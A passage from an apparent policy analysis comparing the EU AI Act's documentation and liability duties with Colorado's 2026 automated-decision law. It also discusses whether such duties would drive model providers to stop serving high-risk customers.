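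According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and clearer powers to inspect them remotely or on site. The office would therefore supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on GPT, but a national authority would normally supervise a bank's tool built on the same model.

However, the large fines mostly apply to breaches of the modest documentation duty in Article 53, and Article 25(4) doesn't apply to hiring until December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act also didn't include Article 25 in its list of provisions that firms can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching. Penalties for a supplier that refused to sign an agreement would probably depend on national law.

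Colorado has a more specific duty. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower one on technology that influences important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must give each deployer:

- the intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them
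- known limitations, including known risks and situations in which nobody should use the technology
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers

The developer must also report important updates, including changes to model parameters and default settings, within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them.

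The developer may provide all this in a form that protects its trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information. This duty appears in the last item of the list, so a developer could argue that it covers only information for consumer notices. Even so, it improves on Article 53, which lets a provider withhold information without telling anyone. A bank that knows its supplier is withholding bias results can at least run more tests of its own.

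| | Article 53 | Article 25(4) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | System providers | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers |
| Start | August 2025 | December 2027 for hiring and credit | January 2027 |
| Limitations | In general terms | As the agreement specifies | Known limitations and risks |
| Changes | Updated documentation | As the agreement specifies | Notice within a reasonable time |
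| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Probably set by national law | $20,000 per violation |

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* is the source of the figure for Colorado. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty, so a bank can't use this law to sue a developer that sends nothing. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a developer 60 days to correct a violation before going to court.

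A foundation model provider may escape the Colorado duty, which applies only where someone marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the technology for important decisions, or did something similar. The law also exempts the maker of a component if it does not actually know that the component ended up in a tool for such decisions. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody intends it for these decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. These exceptions make sense for a company that has nothing to do with hiring, but they also reward a company that avoids finding out how its model is used.

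Draft rules from the attorney general would help firms further down the supply chain. They would require a company that builds someone else's covered technology into its own product to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on (Byte Back, a law firm's blog, 2026). This resembles Schnurr's idea of passing information along existing contracts. It would help less if the original product were a general-purpose model that the law didn't cover.

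The timetable is uncertain. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a public hearing on 26 October 2026, with final rules due before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI has challenged the 2024 law in federal court. The court has barred the attorney general from enforcing that law or its replacement for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

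Accounts differ on xAI's deadline for making that request. Davis Wright Tremaine gave it as 11 June, but LawFuel, a legal news site, puts it at 28 days after the state finalises its rules. If LawFuel is right, the pause will probably run past 1 January, and the order would protect a developer that withheld documentation in the meantime.

Stelling and colleagues explain that California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The possibility of fines makes existing promises more reliable, but may also discourage companies from making new ones.

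### Moving liability to the model provider

Making providers pay part of the damages caused by weaknesses they kept quiet about could give them a financial reason to disclose, without an authority having to check every document. The argument for this is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. For a known weakness in a model, that is usually the provider, because it can warn every customer at once.

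Making the provider liable for every harm would go too far, because it would then insure tools it had never seen. But if it were liable only for weaknesses it knew about, it could protect itself by testing less. Courts would also have to consider what a careful provider should have tested, and it isn't obvious how they would decide that for a model with thousands of uses.

Colorado takes a middle position in discrimination cases. Courts divide responsibility between developer and deployer by relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as the developer intended or marketed it, for example. The two firms generally can't use a contract to make one pay for the other's discrimination. But a developer that supplied the required documentation can still enforce such a clause if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer didn't intend.

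This gives developers a financial reason to document their technology. It also gives them a reason to list as few intended uses as possible. A bank should be suspicious if a salesperson recommends a model for hiring and the documentation doesn't mention that use.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold the maker of a defective component liable for harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A patient injured by a chest-pain tool could benefit, but a rejected job applicant probably couldn't, because the directive covers harm such as injury, property damage and data loss. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault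 easier to prove in other cases.

### Whether providers would leave

The main argument against heavy duties is that a provider could refuse high-risk customers. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold their products if they find the duties uncertain or excessive, and that the loss would be especially serious in fields such as medical treatment. He gives no examples of a supplier that has withheld a product for this reason.

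In the 1980s DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that used a few cents' worth in each of its jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars defending them, then stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. Congress responded with a 1998 law to protect such suppliers, after finding that their legal costs far exceeded anything they could earn from device makers.

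The economics are uncomfortably similar to those of the bank's $450 a year. But DuPont left because of lawsuits, and a duty to share information would cost a provider much less than lawsuits would, especially if the provider can give every customer the same safety manual. Having to negotiate separately with each bank would be much more likely to drive a provider away.

There is little evidence from AI itself. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, but the dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training. When Article 53 began to apply, OpenAI and Google set up ways for customers to request documentation and kept selling in the EU, which shows only that they can tolerate a fairly light duty. In Colorado, xAI challenged the 2024 law in court, and legislators dropped its requirements for risk management and impact assessments but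 kept a duty to inform deployers. Documentation seems to be one of the easier duties for the industry to accept.

There is better evidence that unclear rules deter companies. MedTech Dive reports that many makers of medical AI are concentrating on administrative tools and other products that FDA doesn't regulate. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," said Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works in the field. Although these companies make devices rather than provide models, a model provider would have similar doubts about a duty to supply "necessary information" if the term were left undefined. A short list of required facts would remove much of that doubt, though it wouldn't settle who pays when a model harms someone.

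The 1998 implant law protects a supplier only if its material met the agreed specifications. Legislators could similarly protect model providers from some claims if the providers disclose the weaknesses they know about. Providers would also have to run a minimum set of tests to qualify, because otherwise a provider that knew very little about its model could qualify by disclosing very little.
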